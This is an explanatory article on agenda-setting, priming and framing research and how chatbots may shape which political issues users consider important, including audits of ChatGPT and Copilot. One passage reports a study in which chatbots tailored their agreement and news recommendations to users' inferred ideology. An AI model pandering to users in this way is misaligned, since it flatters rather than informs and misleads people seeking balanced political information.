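# Measuring how conversational AI shifts which issues people consider important

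## What are agenda-setting, priming and framing?

Conversational AI systems, usually called chatbots, answer people's questions in dialogue. Since 2023 most of them have run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to produce new text. People ask chatbots about elections, taxes, wars and other public affairs, and any answer of readable length gives some issues and arguments more room than others. For more than fifty years, researchers have studied whether newspapers and television change which issues people consider important. Most of the concepts for studying whether chatbots do the same come from that work.

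Suppose a city's newspapers and broadcasters run a month of stories about burglary. Residents who would have named housing as the city's worst problem may now name crime. This is agenda-setting, in which a source's emphasis on an issue raises the importance its audience gives that issue. When the same residents judge the mayor, they may give more weight to the mayor's record on crime and less to the buses, which is priming. If the stories dwell on sparse police patrols and hardly mention drug addiction, residents may come to see burglary as a policing problem, which is framing. One news story can have all three effects, so they are hard to separate in practice.

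Much of the literature uses the word "salience" for two different things. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) glosses the salience of issues as prominence, which a researcher can count in a text. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines salience by its effect on an audience, as making information "more noticeable, meaningful, or memorable". Survey researchers also use the word for how much an issue matters to a voter. "Coverage raised the salience of crime" could therefore mean that newspapers gave crime more prominence or that readers came to see it as more important, and it takes evidence to show that the first leads to the second. To avoid this confusion, we can use *emphasis* for how much prominence a text gives an issue or argument, whether by frequency, space, order or how firmly the text commits to it, and *perceived importance* for how much an issue matters in a person's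 own judgement. Agenda-setting is then the claim that emphasis raises perceived importance.

### The Chapel Hill study

In the 1940s American social scientists tried to measure the power of propaganda and found, to their surprise, that it seldom changed anyone's mind. In a 1963 book on the press and foreign policy, Bernard Cohen argued that newspapers often fail to persuade readers of an opinion but are very good at deciding which subjects readers have opinions about.

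Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this during the 1968 US presidential campaign, in a study published in 1972. They asked 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet committed to a candidate, what they were most concerned about, regardless of what politicians were saying. To measure the voters' agenda, they sorted the answers into a few broad issues, such as foreign policy, law and order and civil rights, and counted how many people named each. To measure the media's agenda, they sorted the political news in the newspapers, magazines and television newscasts that reached the town into the same issues, counting major and minor items separately. The two agendas matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of +0.967 for major items. A correlation of +1 would mean that voters' concern rose exactly in step with coverage. Later comparisons of this kind have mostly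 produced correlations of +0.5 or above.

A correlation as high as 0.967 is somewhat suspect because it is based on only a handful of issue categories, and a strong correlation is much easier to get with a handful of points than with fifty. More importantly, it cannot show what caused what. News outlets are businesses that compete for an audience, so editors may cover what their readers already worry about. Editors and readers may also both be reacting to events. In 1968, for example, American soldiers were dying in Vietnam, and a voter with a son of draft age could worry about foreign policy without seeing it on a front page. The study also compared all the voters as a group with all the news, so it cannot show whether the people who saw the most coverage of an issue were the ones who cared most about it.

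### Experiments that changed the news

The Chapel Hill study led to a great deal of research, much of it inconclusive. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, noted that even the most sophisticated studies that looked at a single point in time had found only modest effects, which varied with context. Studies that tracked coverage and public concern over years did better, but they didn't settle which influenced the other. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder therefore ran experiments in which they altered the news and observed the effects.

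Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, were paid $20 to come to converted offices at Yale University on six consecutive days. On the first day they filled in a long questionnaire that included questions about eight national problems. On each of the next four days they watched a network newscast that the researchers had edited, cutting some stories and inserting others from a television archive. The participants thought they were watching a recording of the previous evening's broadcast. They filled in a second questionnaire on the last day, 24 hours after the final newscast. They believed the study was about how the public evaluates news programmes, and none of them expressed any doubt about this afterwards.

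In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence, 18 minutes in all, while 15 others saw no defence news. In the second, in February 1981, the researchers divided 44 people into three groups. Each group saw repeated stories about one problem (defence, pollution or inflation) and none about the other two. The researchers measured perceived importance with four questions about each problem: how important it was, whether the government should do more about it even if that meant higher taxes, how much the participant cared about it, and how often the participant talked about it. The answers added up to a score between 4 and 20.

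In the first experiment, defence rose from sixth to second place among the eight problems for participants who watched defence stories, and did not move in the control group. In the second experiment, defence rose from sixth to fourth and pollution from fifth to second, each in the group that had watched stories about it. Inflation did not move, probably because its average score was already 18.5 out of 20 at the start.

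The changes in rank look larger than the changes in score. After adjusting for starting scores, viewers of the defence stories in the first experiment finished about 1.7 points ahead of the control group on the 16-point range. In the second experiment, the gap was around 2 points for pollution and a little over 1 for defence. The samples were also very small. The researchers assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people to a condition, rather than individuals, so there were even fewer independent units. In the first experiment, dropouts also forced them to merge sessions in a way that confounded condition with time of day. Even so, the researchers assigned sessions at random, so the result cannot be explained by editors catering to their viewers or by outside events, which were the same for everyone.

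*How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) tested agenda-setting outside the laboratory by randomising when real news outlets published articles. The researchers spent nearly five years persuading journalists to allow this. They recruited 48 mostly small US outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each experiment, the researchers picked one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. Two to five outlets then agreed on a specific subject within that area, and each prepared roughly one article. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and fairly quiet, and flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would run. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual. The researchers ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

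The outcome was the number of posts on Twitter (now X) about the whole policy area, not only the subject of the articles. That number rose by 19.4 percent on the first day after publication. Over the week, the articles produced about 13,166 additional posts, equal to 62.7 percent of an average day's volume or 10.4 percent of the week's. The effect had faded to about zero by the sixth day. The number of distinct authors rose by 23.9 percent on the first day, so the increase did not come only from the same people posting more. The effect was similar in size for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across regions of the country.

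This is a large effect for three articles in outlets of modest size, but the estimate is imprecise. King and colleagues kept adding experiments until the result passed a conventional threshold of statistical significance, and a rough confidence interval runs from close to zero to about double the estimate. Many of the participating outlets, including *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine* and *Truthout*, lean left, and nobody knows whether a different set would have had the same effect. More important here, the study measured what people posted. A person may post about water policy this week because everyone else is doing so, and still rank it well below health care. The experiment shows that emphasis in the news can cause public discussion of an issue, but not that anybody's priorities changed. The small New Haven studies remain the more direct evidence of changes in priorities.

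Changing how much coverage an issue gets is also different from changing what the coverage says. Anand, King and colleagues (2025) tested the second in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*. Working with Focus Online, a large German news portal, they showed about 15,000 volunteers a copy of its homepage with either a true or a false story on crime, unemployment, renewable energy or the pay gap between women and men. The stories had a large effect on factual knowledge. When the crime story appeared as ordinary news, 68.5 percent of those who saw the true version correctly said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 percent of those who saw the false one. Policy preferences and attitudes, such as how safe people felt walking alone after dark, hardly changed. But both groups saw a crime story of about the same length in the same position, so the design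 held emphasis on the issue constant, and the researchers did not ask how important crime was. A null result on opinions in such a study is therefore not evidence against agenda-setting.

### Why emphasis might raise importance

There are two main explanations of agenda-setting, and they make different predictions about when it should occur.

One explanation is based on memory. *The End of Framing as we Know it* (Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, 2016) describes the underlying model, in which memory is a network of connected ideas. Encountering an idea activates it, the activation spreads to connected ideas, and all of them are easier to recall for some time afterwards. Psychologists call this ease of recall accessibility. People asked to name the most important problem facing the country name one that comes to mind easily because they have encountered it often or recently, rather than reviewing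 every problem. On this account, exposure should be enough to affect nearly everyone to some degree, even if they don't trust the source or learn anything from it.

The other explanation, inference, goes back to the Chapel Hill study, in which McCombs and Shaw wrote that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount and position of its coverage. When a story is at the top of the front page, readers can infer that editors, whose job is to sort the news, thought it mattered most. They treat the editors' judgement as evidence, much as a patient might take a doctor's persistent questions about a cough as a sign that the cough is serious. If this explanation is right, agenda-setting should depend on whether the audience thinks the source has good reasons for its choices. Readers who discover that a company paid for the top slot should give the story's position less weight.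 Under the memory explanation, the discovery should matter little, because the issue is on their minds either way.

The New Haven data bear on this only indirectly. Iyengar and colleagues found that people who remembered more of the stories did not change their priorities more; the correlations were small and, if anything, slightly negative. The researchers then counted how often participants in the second experiment had argued back while watching. One viewer, for example, dismissed a report on toxic waste because the reporter had admitted there was no evidence of a link to lung disease. The more participants argued back, the less the issue gained in importance for them, with a correlation of −0.40 across the three groups. Those who argued back more mostly knew more about politics to begin with. The researchers concluded that agenda-setting may be close to automatic for people who know little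 about politics and more deliberate for those who know a lot.

That seems a reasonable reading, but these measures do not show which of the two explanations is right. Nobody recorded how quickly defence or pollution came to participants' minds, or what they thought the newscast's choice of stories meant. The type of question probably matters too. Accessibility naturally explains which problems people name unprompted, but it is less obvious why it should raise a rating of defence on a printed form, where everyone, including the control group, sees the word "defence". The explanation matters for chatbots because a user may well read an answer to their own question differently from an editor's front page.

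### Priming and Lenz's objection

Iyengar and colleagues also used their altered newscasts to test priming. They gave the example of a president early in an election season, when the press focuses on a foreign crisis and neglects a worsening economy. The public may worry more about the crisis, which is agenda-setting. People may also start to judge the president mainly on how well he handles the crisis and give little weight to his management of the economy, which is priming.

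A little arithmetic makes the mechanism clear. Suppose a voter gives the president 8 out of 10 on security and 3 out of 10 on the economy, and arrives at an overall rating by taking a weighted average:

overall rating = *w* × 8 + (1 − *w*) × 3

*w* is the weight on security. If both issues count equally, *w* is 0.5 and the president's rating is 5.5. If weeks of security news push *w* up to 0.8, the rating rises to 7. If the news turns to the economy and *w* falls to 0.2, the rating drops to 4. The voter's view of the president's record on each issue stays the same in all three cases.

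Nobody can observe *w* directly, so researchers usually infer it from how closely people's ratings of a leader on one issue track their overall ratings of that leader. In the second New Haven experiment, participants rated Jimmy Carter, who had just left office. The correlation between his rating on defence and his overall rating was 0.88 among those who had watched the defence stories and 0.53 among the others. The corresponding correlations were 0.63 and 0.42 for pollution, and 0.63 and 0.39 for inflation. Inflation coverage had not raised the perceived importance of inflation, so if the inflation result is real, an issue can gain weight in judgements of a leader without people calling it more important when asked directly.

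It may not be real, because with about 15 people in each group, only the defence gap is distinguishable from chance on a standard test for the difference between two correlations. The first experiment's results were even less consistent. With defence coverage, Carter's defence rating was more strongly correlated with his overall rating, as predicted, but much more weakly correlated with judgements of his competence.

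*Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz, 2009) drew attention to a deeper problem with inferring weights from correlations, because voters may adopt the views of a candidate they already support. For example, a voter may have long supported a candidate for reasons unrelated to trade. When the campaign turns to trade, the voter learns that the candidate favours tariffs and decides that tariffs are a good idea. If enough voters do the same, a survey late in the campaign will find a stronger link between trade opinions and votes than a survey taken before the campaign. The change will look just like priming, even though nobody has given trade more weight in choosing a candidate.

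Researchers can distinguish these two explanations with a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, but not with a single survey. The panel records what people thought about the issue before the campaign took it up. If priming is occurring, those earlier opinions should begin to predict changes in support for the candidates. If people are adopting their side's position, earlier support should predict changes in opinion. Lenz used panel data to reanalyse four cases of apparent priming and found little evidence of priming in any of them. Media and campaign attention had informed some people of where the parties or candidates stood, and these people had then often adopted their preferred side's position.

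The objection applies most strongly to policy positions, which many voters hold loosely. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a news report on Lenz's later book *Follow the Leader?*, sums up the book's argument that US presidential voters choose by a candidate's performance, even where the candidate's policies conflict with their own. Priming could therefore still occur in cases like the example above, in which the voter is weighing a president's record. The Carter ratings were also about performance, but the objection could still apply to them. After a week of stories about military weakness, a viewer who already disliked Carter could have rated him lower on defence to match that dislike, which would have raised the correlation without any change in weights.

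Tesler (2015), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He argues that new information should often prime attitudes that people hold firmly, such as party attachment or religious commitment, because these are too settled to change. When attention turns to an issue on which people have only weak views, they should instead revise those views to fit what they already believe. If he is right, priming and opinion change are both real, and which occurs depends on how settled the attitude was beforehand. Either way, to claim priming, researchers need to know what people thought before they received the message.

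### Framing, and two things that go by that name

Agenda-setting and priming concern which issues get attention, while framing concerns how people understand an issue. Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of something and making them stand out in a text to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in US foreign news. In that frame, the problem was certain civil wars, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgement was that the rebels were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side. A frame need not include all four elements.

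A text's omissions can matter as much as its emphasis. Entman gives the example of American newspapers before the 1991 Gulf War, which debated whether to go to war at once or to try sanctions first, with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame, so readers had little occasion to form a view on it. He also cites Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock, who found that a majority of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

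The best-known demonstration of a framing effect comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another version described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain option in this version, although only the wording had changed.

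Entman illustrates his definition with the disease problem, but that is a different kind of frame from the Cold War frame, and Cacciatore and colleagues insist on the distinction. An equivalence frame, like the disease problem, presents logically identical information in different words. An emphasis frame, like the Cold War frame, selects some facts or considerations over others, so two audiences receive different content. Cacciatore and colleagues argue that Entman's definition is so loose that almost any difference between two texts would count as a difference in framing, and that it makes framing hard to tell from agenda-setting. McCombs and others accept that overlap and treat framing as an extension of agenda-setting, from which issues are prominent to which attributes of an issue are prominent. Cacciatore and colleagues would rather drop the general word "framing" and have each study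 state which type it means.

This is partly because they think the mechanisms differ. They say agenda-setting and priming make something easier to retrieve, and so should affect nearly everyone exposed. Framing proper draws on a way of understanding that the person already has, so a frame that matches nothing in the person's mind should have no effect. It is doubtful how cleanly these processes separate in real people, but the practical half of their argument is hard to dispute. Equivalence frames are rare outside the laboratory. Two reports on a proposed mine, one about jobs and the other about the river, differ in their facts and the strength of their arguments as well as their emphasis. If readers of the first are more favourable to the mine, the reason may be the emphasis, something new they learned, or a better argument.

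## How could a chatbot change priorities when the user chooses the question?

The New Haven viewers had no say in which stories they watched, but a chatbot user chooses the question, which seems to leave little room for agenda-setting. Someone who asks about rent control already has housing in mind, so the answer is unlikely to have put it there. If all political questions were like this, the topics of chatbot answers would reflect people's existing priorities rather than change them.

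A similar objection concerns who asks chatbots about politics. A television newscast can reach someone who is waiting for the football, and a social media feed shows politics to people who opened it for other reasons. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?*, an article based on a survey of 1,461 people in Germany shortly before the 2024 European elections, argues that chatbots are different because users have to prompt them. People with little interest in politics are unlikely to think of a political question, and asking one takes some prior knowledge. In the survey, people with more interest in politics, more trust in news and richer news diets used chatbots more for political information. These people may also be harder to influence, as the better-informed viewers in New Haven seem to have been.

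A user's question rarely settles everything that goes into the answer, though there are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot works like a front page. Search engine users also choose what to type, but they then see a list of sources and decide which to open. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a research summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, contrasts that list with the single, fluent answer that a chatbot returns. Chatbot users pick the subject but leave the system to choose most of what the answer includes.

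### What the question leaves open

Suppose Marta, a voter preparing for a city election, asks a chatbot, "What should I care about in this election?" The answer lists housing, crime, public transport and schools. Marta has left the choice of issues to the chatbot, much as a newspaper reader leaves it to an editor, so the objection that users choose the issues themselves does not apply here. If the city's water pipes are failing and the answer omits them, Marta may never ask about them.

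Next, Marta asks whether the city should build a planned tram line. Until now she has thought only about her journey to work, but the answer also discusses the cost to taxpayers, air pollution and the loss of parking outside shops. She didn't raise any of these considerations herself. If she comes away thinking that air pollution is one of the city's worst problems, a question about one issue has made another seem more important to her. This doesn't require an open question, so it could happen in far more conversations. It is also a by-product of fuller answers, which many users want. In the international survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the most common reason for using chatbots for news, given by 42 percent of users, was to get more depth or explanation.

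The tram answer also orders its points, opening with three paragraphs on cost and ending with one line on pollution. Marta might take this order as a ranking, or she might stop reading before the end. Both would favour cost, but she interprets the order only in the first case.

The chatbot ends its answer by offering to compare what the candidates would spend on the tram, and Marta types "yes". Her reply is technically the next question, but the chatbot suggested its subject. Over several turns, such offers could lead her far from what she first wanted to know.

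The best evidence on how people continue these conversations comes from *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study by Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. In March and April 2026, 2,009 chatbot users in Germany questioned a chatbot that the researchers had built into an online survey, first about a political topic of their choice and then about an assigned one. In the free-choice task, about two-thirds of first follow-ups took up the subject of the previous answer, and 56 percent developed it further. By the third follow-up, only 14 percent did so, as people increasingly wrote comments or short replies such as "yes" and "thanks". The researchers interpret these replies as people finishing the conversation. But a "yes" can also accept an offer like the one Marta received, and the study did not count acceptances separately.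 Fewer than 7 percent of follow-ups openly disagreed with the answer, although people can disagree without typing it.

Finally, Marta mentions that her son has asthma, and the chatbot lists air pollution first in its next answer about the election. The new order may suit her well, but she did not ask the chatbot to rank city issues by how they affect her son's asthma, and she may not notice that it has done so.

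People seem to type such details fairly rarely. Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users’ Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT’s Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, asked US adults to research an assigned topic, such as immigration or artificial sweeteners, with ChatGPT. In the 747 conversations they could analyse, only 10 percent of users gave any context about themselves or their purpose, and only 2.1 percent of prompts contained it. In the German free-choice task, about 6 percent of opening prompts ran to more than one sentence. These figures don't cover what a chatbot has stored from earlier conversations. Medienanstalt NRW points out that commercial chatbots may draw on a user's history and saved preferences, and that outsiders have no systematic way to check how this changes the answers. Researchers can, however, test details that users include in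 the question, as a Norwegian audit in the next section does.

### Agenda cueing

Marta might treat the chatbot's selection as a sign of what matters. In 2013, Raymond Pingree and Elizabeth Stoycheff developed the inference explanation of agenda-setting by news media into a theory they called agenda cueing. In this theory, people first notice, perhaps only from headlines, which issues get a lot of coverage. When asked to name the country's most important problems, they then rely on that impression instead of making their own judgement. Pingree and Stoycheff contrast this with agenda reasoning, in which people learn from the content of the coverage why a problem is serious. Cueing should work best on people who believe that journalists choose stories by their importance to society, a belief Pingree and Stoycheff call gatekeeping trust.

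Bryanov (2023), in *Delegating Issue Importance Judgments*, tested the theory with an imitation of Google News. The final sample was 785 US adults from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw three screenshots with eight real headlines apiece. Six of the 24 headlines were about abortion for some participants and drug abuse for the others, and no one saw headlines about both. Participants marked the stories they would have chosen to read but couldn't open them, so they had little chance to learn why either problem was serious. Bryanov also varied the label at the top of the feed, which read "top stories", "most viewed" or "recommended". The "recommended" label came with a note that other users had recommended the stories as important.

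Participants then answered a most-important-problem question, which asks people to name the country's most important problems in their own words. Of all participants, 10.8 percent named the issue their feed had emphasised, and 4.6 percent named the one it had left out. Because each person's issue was assigned at random, the difference of about 6 points is good evidence of an effect. The effect is small, since nearly nine in ten people did not name the emphasised issue. Bryanov measured it shortly after exposure, so the experiment cannot show whether it lasted.

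The labels help to distinguish inference from memory. Bryanov scored each issue from 0, if a participant did not name it, to 1, if the participant put it first. The average gap between the emphasised issue and the missing one was 0.072 under "top stories" and 0.027 under the two labels that credited other users. The headlines were the same under all three labels, so they should have been about equally easy to remember. Memory alone therefore does not easily explain this difference, although it could still account for part of the overall effect. The gap was largest, at 0.114, among people with high gatekeeping trust who saw "top stories", but this pattern only just passed a lenient, one-sided statistical test and needs replication.

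In a second experiment with the same participants, Bryanov changed only the order of the stories. The feed imitated the technology section of Google News and always contained stories about both AI regulation and cybersecurity, with one issue in the top four places and the other in the bottom four. Almost 32 percent of participants named the issue at the top as an important technology problem, and just over 31 percent named the one at the bottom. The order had no detectable effect overall, though it had a small one among participants who saw the "top stories" label. Bryanov suggests that people had no reason to see the order as a ranking, because Google News sorts stories by time and theme. A numbered list under the heading "Key issues in this election" would look much more like a ranking. Marta's tram answer only put cost first, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a strong effect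 there.

Agenda cueing is also harder to apply to chatbots because the user often chooses the subject. A reader who sees six headlines about abortion can infer that somebody considered abortion important, but Marta cannot sensibly infer this about the tram, because she brought it up. She can infer it only about subjects the chatbot added without her asking, such as the air pollution. On the inference account, a chatbot's influence should therefore be strongest after open questions and weakest on the subject the user named. On the memory account, it should not matter who raised the subject, since reading about trams for ten minutes should bring them to mind either way.

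It is also unclear whether people have anything like gatekeeping trust in chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 44 percent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users, but people can think a chatbot is accurate without thinking that it selects issues by their importance. In Pingree and Stoycheff's original experiment, gatekeeping trust changed the size of the effect and general trust in the media did not. Bryanov's "top stories" label combined the authority of news outlets with that of Google, so the experiment cannot show which one participants deferred to. If it was Google, a well-known chatbot might have similar authority. A Dutch study of a voice assistant, described later, comes closer to testing conversation itself.

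### Shared or scattered priorities

How these effects add up across a population depends on whether different people get the same emphasis. Many people use the same few systems. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 49 percent of US adults used chatbots and 44 percent used ChatGPT. In the North Rhine-Westphalia study, 43 percent of participants used only one chatbot, and ChatGPT was by far the most popular. If ChatGPT usually puts housing first when people ask what matters in an election, it could move many people slightly in the same direction. When one newspaper leads with crime and another with schools, their effects can partly cancel out, but there is less to offset the emphasis of a single dominant chatbot.

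Personalisation could have the opposite effect. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* points out that people can ask a chatbot only for news on a favourite topic, or for news without war and conflict. Marta may hear mostly about air pollution while her neighbour, who owns a shop, hears mostly about parking. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* says such answers might splinter public discourse, but adds that chatbots can also introduce people to a wider range of perspectives. Losing shared priorities would matter because, as Bryanov notes, democratic theory relies on citizens sharing some understanding of which problems are most pressing.

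The two possibilities would look different in a survey. If many people receive the same emphasis, chatbot users' answers to the most-important-problem question should concentrate on fewer issues than those of similar people who don't use chatbots. Personalisation should spread users' answers over more issues. Averages could miss its effects, because Marta's greater concern about pollution and her neighbour's lesser concern would cancel out. Both could happen in the same conversation if everyone gets the same list after an open question and then different answers as the conversation goes on.

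These are still predictions, and large events may keep people's priorities similar whatever chatbots do. The war in Iran had broken out about a month before the North Rhine-Westphalia survey. Many participants asked about war and conflict in the free-choice task, so they evidently had much of their agenda before they used the chatbot.

### How many people ask, and how open are their questions?

The reported share of people who use chatbots for politics depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. In a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information about those elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In April 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 US adults a broader question, about using chatbots to become informed about politics (*Views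 on AI in elections*, 2026). Fifty-six percent said they never did so, which suggests that up to 44 percent did at least occasionally.

Pew's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15 percent of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. Internationally, the Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent between 2025 and 2026, and only 1 percent called AI their main source. The executive summary of its report lists the US among several countries with no increase, but the two results don't necessarily conflict because Pew did not ask about weekly use.

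British surveys had similar results. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters for the UK AI Security Institute just after the July 2024 general election. Before the election, 32 percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had used chatbots to research current affairs or political issues. Asked about their sources of political information, 9 percent named chatbots and 54 percent named television. Luxton, Frelin and colleagues (2026), in *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, surveyed people in the week before the 2026 Scottish election and found that 71 percent had never used a chatbot for election purposes, but a quarter of those aged 25 to 34 had done so often or very often.

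Suppose all of the 8 percent in Pew's October survey received an answer that emphasised one issue, and responded as strongly as Bryanov's participants did. The share of all adults naming that issue would be roughly half a percentage point higher than if the answers had left it out (0.08 × 6.2 ≈ 0.5). The effect might be larger if people had repeated conversations, and smaller if they asked a narrower range of questions.

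AI-written text also reaches many people who never open a chatbot, through summaries in search results. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77 percent of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. This weakens the objection that only politically interested people get political answers from AI, although someone still has to type the search. It is also unclear how many of the summaries are about politics. Google turns them off for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, but shows them for more general questions about current events.

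None of these surveys counted how many political questions leave the choice of issues to the chatbot, so nobody can yet say how common Marta's first question is, but Pew's results give a hint. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the October survey, 76 percent of the people who used chatbots for election information wanted candidates' positions and 71 percent wanted to check claims. Those are mostly questions on subjects the user has already chosen. But 40 percent, or about 3 percent of all U.S. adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, which can easily include which issues to consider. These figures count people rather than questions, and because the survey included only 427 such users, the 40 percent has a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

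The North Rhine-Westphalia study has the actual prompts, but its researchers sorted them by length, grammatical form and other features, not by whether they named an issue. They classed 81 percent of opening prompts in the free-choice task as factual questions. This category doesn't show whether the user chose the issue, because "What are today's main political topics?" is both factual and completely open. Bare keywords such as "Iran war" made up 27 percent of opening prompts, overlapping with the factual questions. The 54 percent that referred to a specific event are more informative, because those users had already chosen their subject. At most 46 percent could therefore have left it open, and the true share was probably much lower, because a question about inflation or international law names a subject without naming an event. The instructions also told participants to look into a political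 topic that currently concerned or interested them, which discouraged them from asking the chatbot what they should care about.

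## Which issues do chatbots bring up when asked about politics?

When Marta asked what she should care about in the city election, the chatbot listed housing, crime, public transport and schools. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so one list reveals little about which issues it usually emphasises. To find out, researchers have to ask many times and count the issues that come up. The result is an *answer agenda*, the distribution of issues across a chatbot's answers to a defined set of questions.

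Many political audits of chatbots measure which side the answers take rather than which issues they raise. A chatbot could be even-handed on every issue and still mention immigration far more often than pensions. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six language models Swedish-language writing tasks before Sweden's 2026 parliamentary election and compared the stances in the texts with those of the eight parties in parliament. All six models' stances were closest to those of the Social Democrats, although no model clearly favoured one party across issues and tasks. Because the researchers supplied the issues, the results don't show which ones the models would have raised unprompted.

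### How an issue audit works

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) audited four search engines and two chatbots, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election and the week before that year's US presidential election. For the European election they counted mentions of parties and politicians, and for the US election they also counted mentions of issues.

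An audit's questions must not name an issue, or the answers will repeat it. For the US election, Damião and colleagues gave the chatbots four prompts. One was "What issues should I care the most about during american elections?", which is almost exactly what Marta asked. Another was the same question from someone who identified as American, and the other two were short phrases about the most important issues and the candidates' policies. By contrast, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes a project in which researchers asked models about the importance of 17 named issues taken from opinion polls, such as health care and unemployment. Their data can show how a model describes health care, but not whether it would have brought up the issue unprompted.

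The prompts should also resemble what people type. An audit that used only full, polite sentences would miss users who type just a keyword or two. Damião and colleagues used both styles, but they wrote the prompts themselves and acknowledge that real searches are more varied.

The researchers then repeat the questions, because language models choose their words partly at random. Repeating them over several weeks can also help detect changes to the model. The 2024 election project asked some questions whose answers could reflect the news and others whose answers should have stayed the same throughout the campaign. If the answers to the stable questions change, the likely cause is a change to the model rather than the news.

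Location and language may matter too. Damião and colleagues sent their searches through internet connections in five European countries and 15 US counties, and opened a fresh browser for every query so earlier searches could not affect the results. They queried the chatbots from fewer places because earlier research had given no sign that answers vary within a country.

Information about the user probably matters more. According to Fortune (2025), the 2024 election project found that answers shifted to varying degrees when users added a detail such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Users may also reveal their politics indirectly. *AI Pandering* had language models play users with political personas, who talked to chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating an ideology. The chatbots adjusted how much they agreed with users based on the ideology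 they inferred, and recommended different news sources to different personas. An audit that sends a single question from a blank account cannot detect these effects.

Researchers then sort the answers into issues. Damião and colleagues used a list of 15, including the economy, abortion, immigration, gun policy and education, drawn from two surveys of voters. All such coding was once done by hand. Automated classification has made much larger projects possible, according to a review by Frank Baumgartner, Shaun Bevan and Miklós Sebők summarised in poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026). Damião and colleagues had GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, read each answer and mark the issues in it. They revised its instructions until it had coded 100 search results in a row correctly, then checked a new random sample of 100 results and found no errors.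 An error rate of about 3 percent could still produce a clean sample of that size. The search results were also only headlines and web addresses, and an issue is easier to miss in a long chatbot answer.

The list of issues limits what an audit can find. Housing came first in Marta's answer, but it is not among the 15 issues. A coder using this scheme would have to leave housing out or count it as part of the economy. If it were left out, a chatbot that always put housing first would look the same as one that never mentioned it. If it were counted as part of the economy, that chatbot would look the same as one that emphasized inflation.

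The last step before any comparison is to compute shares:

share of an issue = (mentions of that issue ÷ mentions of all issues) × 100

If a set of answers mentions issues 50 times and eight of those mentions are of health care, health care has a share of 16 percent. Damião and colleagues counted each issue at most once per answer. This stops one long answer from dominating the count, but it ignores the order of issues and the space each one gets, so an issue with three paragraphs counts the same as one with three words. It also makes differences in emphasis look smaller. If every answer lists ten issues, none of them can have a share above 10 percent, even if the economy comes first every time and takes up half the text.

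### Results from the US and Norway

Damião and colleagues grouped their 15 issues by how much more each mattered to one party's voters than to the other's. Issues that Republicans cared about more made up 83 percent of Google's issue mentions. This was partly due to the economy, which matters to most voters but somewhat more to Republicans. Without it, the figure was 62 percent. The other three search engines were fairly balanced.

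The chatbots were more balanced than Google. Copilot's distribution closely resembled that of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, perhaps because Copilot could search the web. ChatGPT, which the researchers used without web access, mentioned issues that mattered slightly more to Republicans about as often as those that mattered slightly more to Democrats. However, it mentioned issues that mattered much more to Republicans almost twice as often as those that mattered much more to Democrats. Grouping issues this way gives some indication of partisan balance but doesn't show which issues each chatbot mentioned, so two chatbots could have identical results even if one talks mainly about immigration and the other about a different issue in the same group.

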